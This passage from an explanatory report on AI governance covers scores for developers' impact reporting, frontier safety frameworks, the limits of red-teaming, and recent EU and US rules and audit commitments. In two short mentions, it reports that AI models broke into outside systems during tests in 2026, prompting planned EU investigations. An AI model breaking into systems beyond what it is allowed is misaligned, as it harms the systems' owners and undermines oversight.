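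- 0 if the report had nothing on the impact;
- 1 for a vague mention, such as a statement that the company checks for bias;
- 2 for a result without enough explanation of the method;
- 3 for enough detail to understand the result properly.

For energy use and financial cost, they gave credit for information about hardware and resources instead of test results.

Developers scored an average of 0.77 and outsiders 2.64, based on the study's combined quarterly figures. The table breaks down the reports that developers published at release.

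| Impact | All 186 reports, 2018–2025 | 17 reports from 2022 | 47 reports from January–September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 0.91 | 1.12 | 0.81 |
| Worse performance for some groups | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| Bias and stereotypes | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.57 |
| Energy use and emissions | 0.66 | 1.71 | 0.23 |
| Financial cost | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.36 |
| Privacy | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
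| Working conditions of data workers and moderators | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.06 |

Across all the reports, no type of impact averaged as high as 1, the score for a vague mention. Only 15 of the 186 reports (8%) included anything about the people who label data or moderate content. Sensitive content scored highest, probably because a chatbot that produces hate speech quickly embarrasses the company that made it.

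Reporting on energy use fell the most. The sample contained different developers in 2022 and 2025, which could explain some of the change, but Reuel and colleagues also found declines at individual companies. Meta, for example, described its bias tests in some detail for its models up to Llama 2, but only vaguely for its most recent release.

The researchers also interviewed ten people who worked for model developers. One said the environment had become a touchy subject, and that companies reported nothing because they didn't want to look bad. Another said bias was something "we downplay" in the current political climate, and that companies often ran such tests only if they would "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Ten interviews are too few to show how common these motives are, but the answers fit the pattern in the reports.

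The scores varied widely between developers. Google averaged 1.30, Meta 1.18, OpenAI 0.74, Anthropic 0.51 and the French company Mistral 0.32. The scores reflect how much detail a company publishes about its tests rather than how much testing it does, so thorough private testing scores 0 and a detailed account of a badly designed test can score 3. The seven impacts also leave out weapons and hacking, on which Anthropic has published a great deal.

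The gap between 0.77 and 2.64 also exaggerates how much better outsiders do. The researchers found most outside studies by searching for tests of a particular harm, so they would have missed papers without one. A developer that scores 3 for its tests on both bias and hate speech but reports nothing on the other five impacts averages 0.86 (6 ÷ 7). An outsider who tests equally well, but only for bias, would apparently average 3, because outsiders could hardly average 2.64 if the impacts they left out counted as zeros.

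Outsiders fill some of the gaps, since anyone with access to a model can test its answers for bias. But they can't work out how much electricity its training used, or what its data workers earned, unless the developer tells them. They also concentrate on popular models, mainly American and, to a lesser extent, Chinese. Reuel and colleagues warn that less prominent models get much less scrutiny.

### How well risk management is known to work

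Leading developers have written much more about catastrophic risks. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks, which describe how they plan to manage severe risks as their models improve. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review that more than 100 experts helped write, most frameworks focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, hacking, and models that act autonomously. Only a minority deal with large-scale discrimination or the sexual exploitation of children.

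The frameworks commonly rely on "if-then" commitments. For example, a company promises to add safeguards if tests show that a model could help a novice make a weapon. These commitments have had some effect. In 2025, several developers released models with extra safeguards because their tests couldn't rule out this danger, although nobody measured whether the safeguards prevented any harm.

The same label can mean different things in different frameworks. In the versions the experts compared, Meta would not release a model rated "high" risk, while OpenAI could release one with suitable safeguards. The two companies also defined "high" differently, so a buyer can't assume that Meta's rule is stricter in practice.

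The experts are uncertain how effective the frameworks are. Most of the frameworks are new, companies disclose little about how they apply them, and there are no standard outside audits. An earlier study of voluntary commitments found that companies had kept some much better than others. There is no established way to check a developer's judgement that a risk is acceptable before it releases the model. Unlike the aviation and nuclear industries, AI companies seldom set numerical limits on risk.

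The experts are similarly cautious about red-teaming. They value it because testers can adapt their attacks to each system, but they note doubts about whether another team would get the same results. The results depend on who the testers are, what instructions they have, how many rounds they attempt and which tools the model can use.

This judgement rests on evidence published before December 2025, so it doesn't account for OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra or the real break-ins during tests in 2026. But there is still very little evidence of how much these measures reduce harm in the real world, which was the main gap the experts identified.

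### What laws and promises now require

A government can require a company to assess a system, test it, publish information about it or let an outsider check it. A company can meet one of these duties without meeting the others. For example, it could publish a safety framework that promises very few tests, or run hundreds of tests and keep the results secret. The table shows which duties are most prominent in the main recent rules.

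| Rule | Main duties | Outside check | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: certain high-risk systems | Assess effects on fundamental rights | Users report results to a regulator | Probably applies from 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act: most capable general-purpose models | Assess risks and test the model, including with deliberate attacks | European Commission can evaluate the model | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
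| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 15 days | No compulsory audit | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours | No compulsory audit | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Similar to the California and New York laws | Yearly independent audit from 2028 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |
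| White House accord | Set up an internal safety team | Hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026 | Voluntary; signed in September 2026 |

The EU has postponed much of its AI Act. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, reports that a new regulation moved the deadline for most high-risk systems to December 2027. The fundamental-rights assessment is part of the Act's rules for high-risk systems, so the delay probably covers it too. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only gave the EU more time. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives 2028 as the year the whole Act will take full effect.

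The assessment will also apply narrowly. Under the 2024 version of the Act, the only private firms that must complete it are those that provide public services or use AI to assess people for credit or insurance. An ordinary shop chain would not have to complete one for its hiring chatbot, even though the Act classes hiring software as high-risk.

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to carry out and document adversarial testing, which is close to what most companies call red-teaming. A voluntary code of practice offers guidance on how to comply. More than two dozen companies had signed it by December 2025, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Meta. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the European Commission can now fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

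The first real test of these powers may come soon. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models had broken into outside systems during tests. Some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers such testing, according to an October article in The Next Web. If they are right, the law could require developers to attack their models before release but do little to regulate the safety of those tests.

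The American state laws rely more on publication. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) says New York's law applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Publishing a framework lets outsiders compare a company's conduct with its promises, but the company still writes most of those promises. Illinois's law goes further and is the first in any state to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

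The White House accord could bring in outside auditors sooner. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire them by the end of December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). But minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, a month after the companies must choose their auditors. The audits' value will depend on what the auditors may examine, whether they can publish bad results, and whether a company can replace an auditor it dislikes. New York City's hiring law shows that a compulsory audit may reveal little when the rules on these points are weak.

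The accord is also only a promise. Members of Congress have proposed three major bills to regulate frontier AI, but none had become law by 4 December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* said it was too early to judge in detail how the new laws would affect companies' practices or the risks themselves. It is still too early to judge the effects of the New York and Illinois laws, which haven't yet taken effect.

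### Where the practices remain local

The practices are now common among the largest developers, but what each company does still depends heavily on its own rules. Smaller developers face fewer legal duties and receive less outside testing. Companies that buy AI may have to assess it without the supplier's information, and suppliers may know little about how their customers will use the product.

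Adoption varies just as much by the kind of harm, even within a single company. Developers of the most capable models usually red-team them to test whether they will help with weapons or hacking. Impact assessments and bias audits are more common for systems that make decisions about people, where discrimination is an obvious legal risk. Hardly any developers report on the working conditions of the people who label data, even those that publish hundreds of pages about a new model.

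Comparing countries is harder because researchers have studied so few of them. Only nine of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed included participants from Asia. Seventeen Chinese AI companies did make safety commitments in December 2024, and South Korea has passed a law with requirements for "high-impact" AI in critical sectors. But outsiders know less about how Asian companies carry out assessments and tests than about how American and British companies do.

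National law seems to influence what staff pay attention to. Deng and colleagues found that practitioners in Europe were consistently more aware of responsible AI and often mentioned EU regulations, especially on privacy. Practitioners ranked privacy as their top concern in each of four surveys. Yet it scored only 0.28 in developers' release reports, so companies can publish almost nothing about a concern that their staff consider important.

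Awareness also doesn't ensure that organisations do the work. Deng and colleagues found that organisations in finance, healthcare and recruitment, where privacy and discrimination laws already applied, often formally required fairness testing but rarely provided the support or expertise it needed. The new AI laws could easily have the same result. To find out, researchers could choose companies at random in several countries, ask each for its most recent assessment or red-team report, and check what the company did about the problems listed there.
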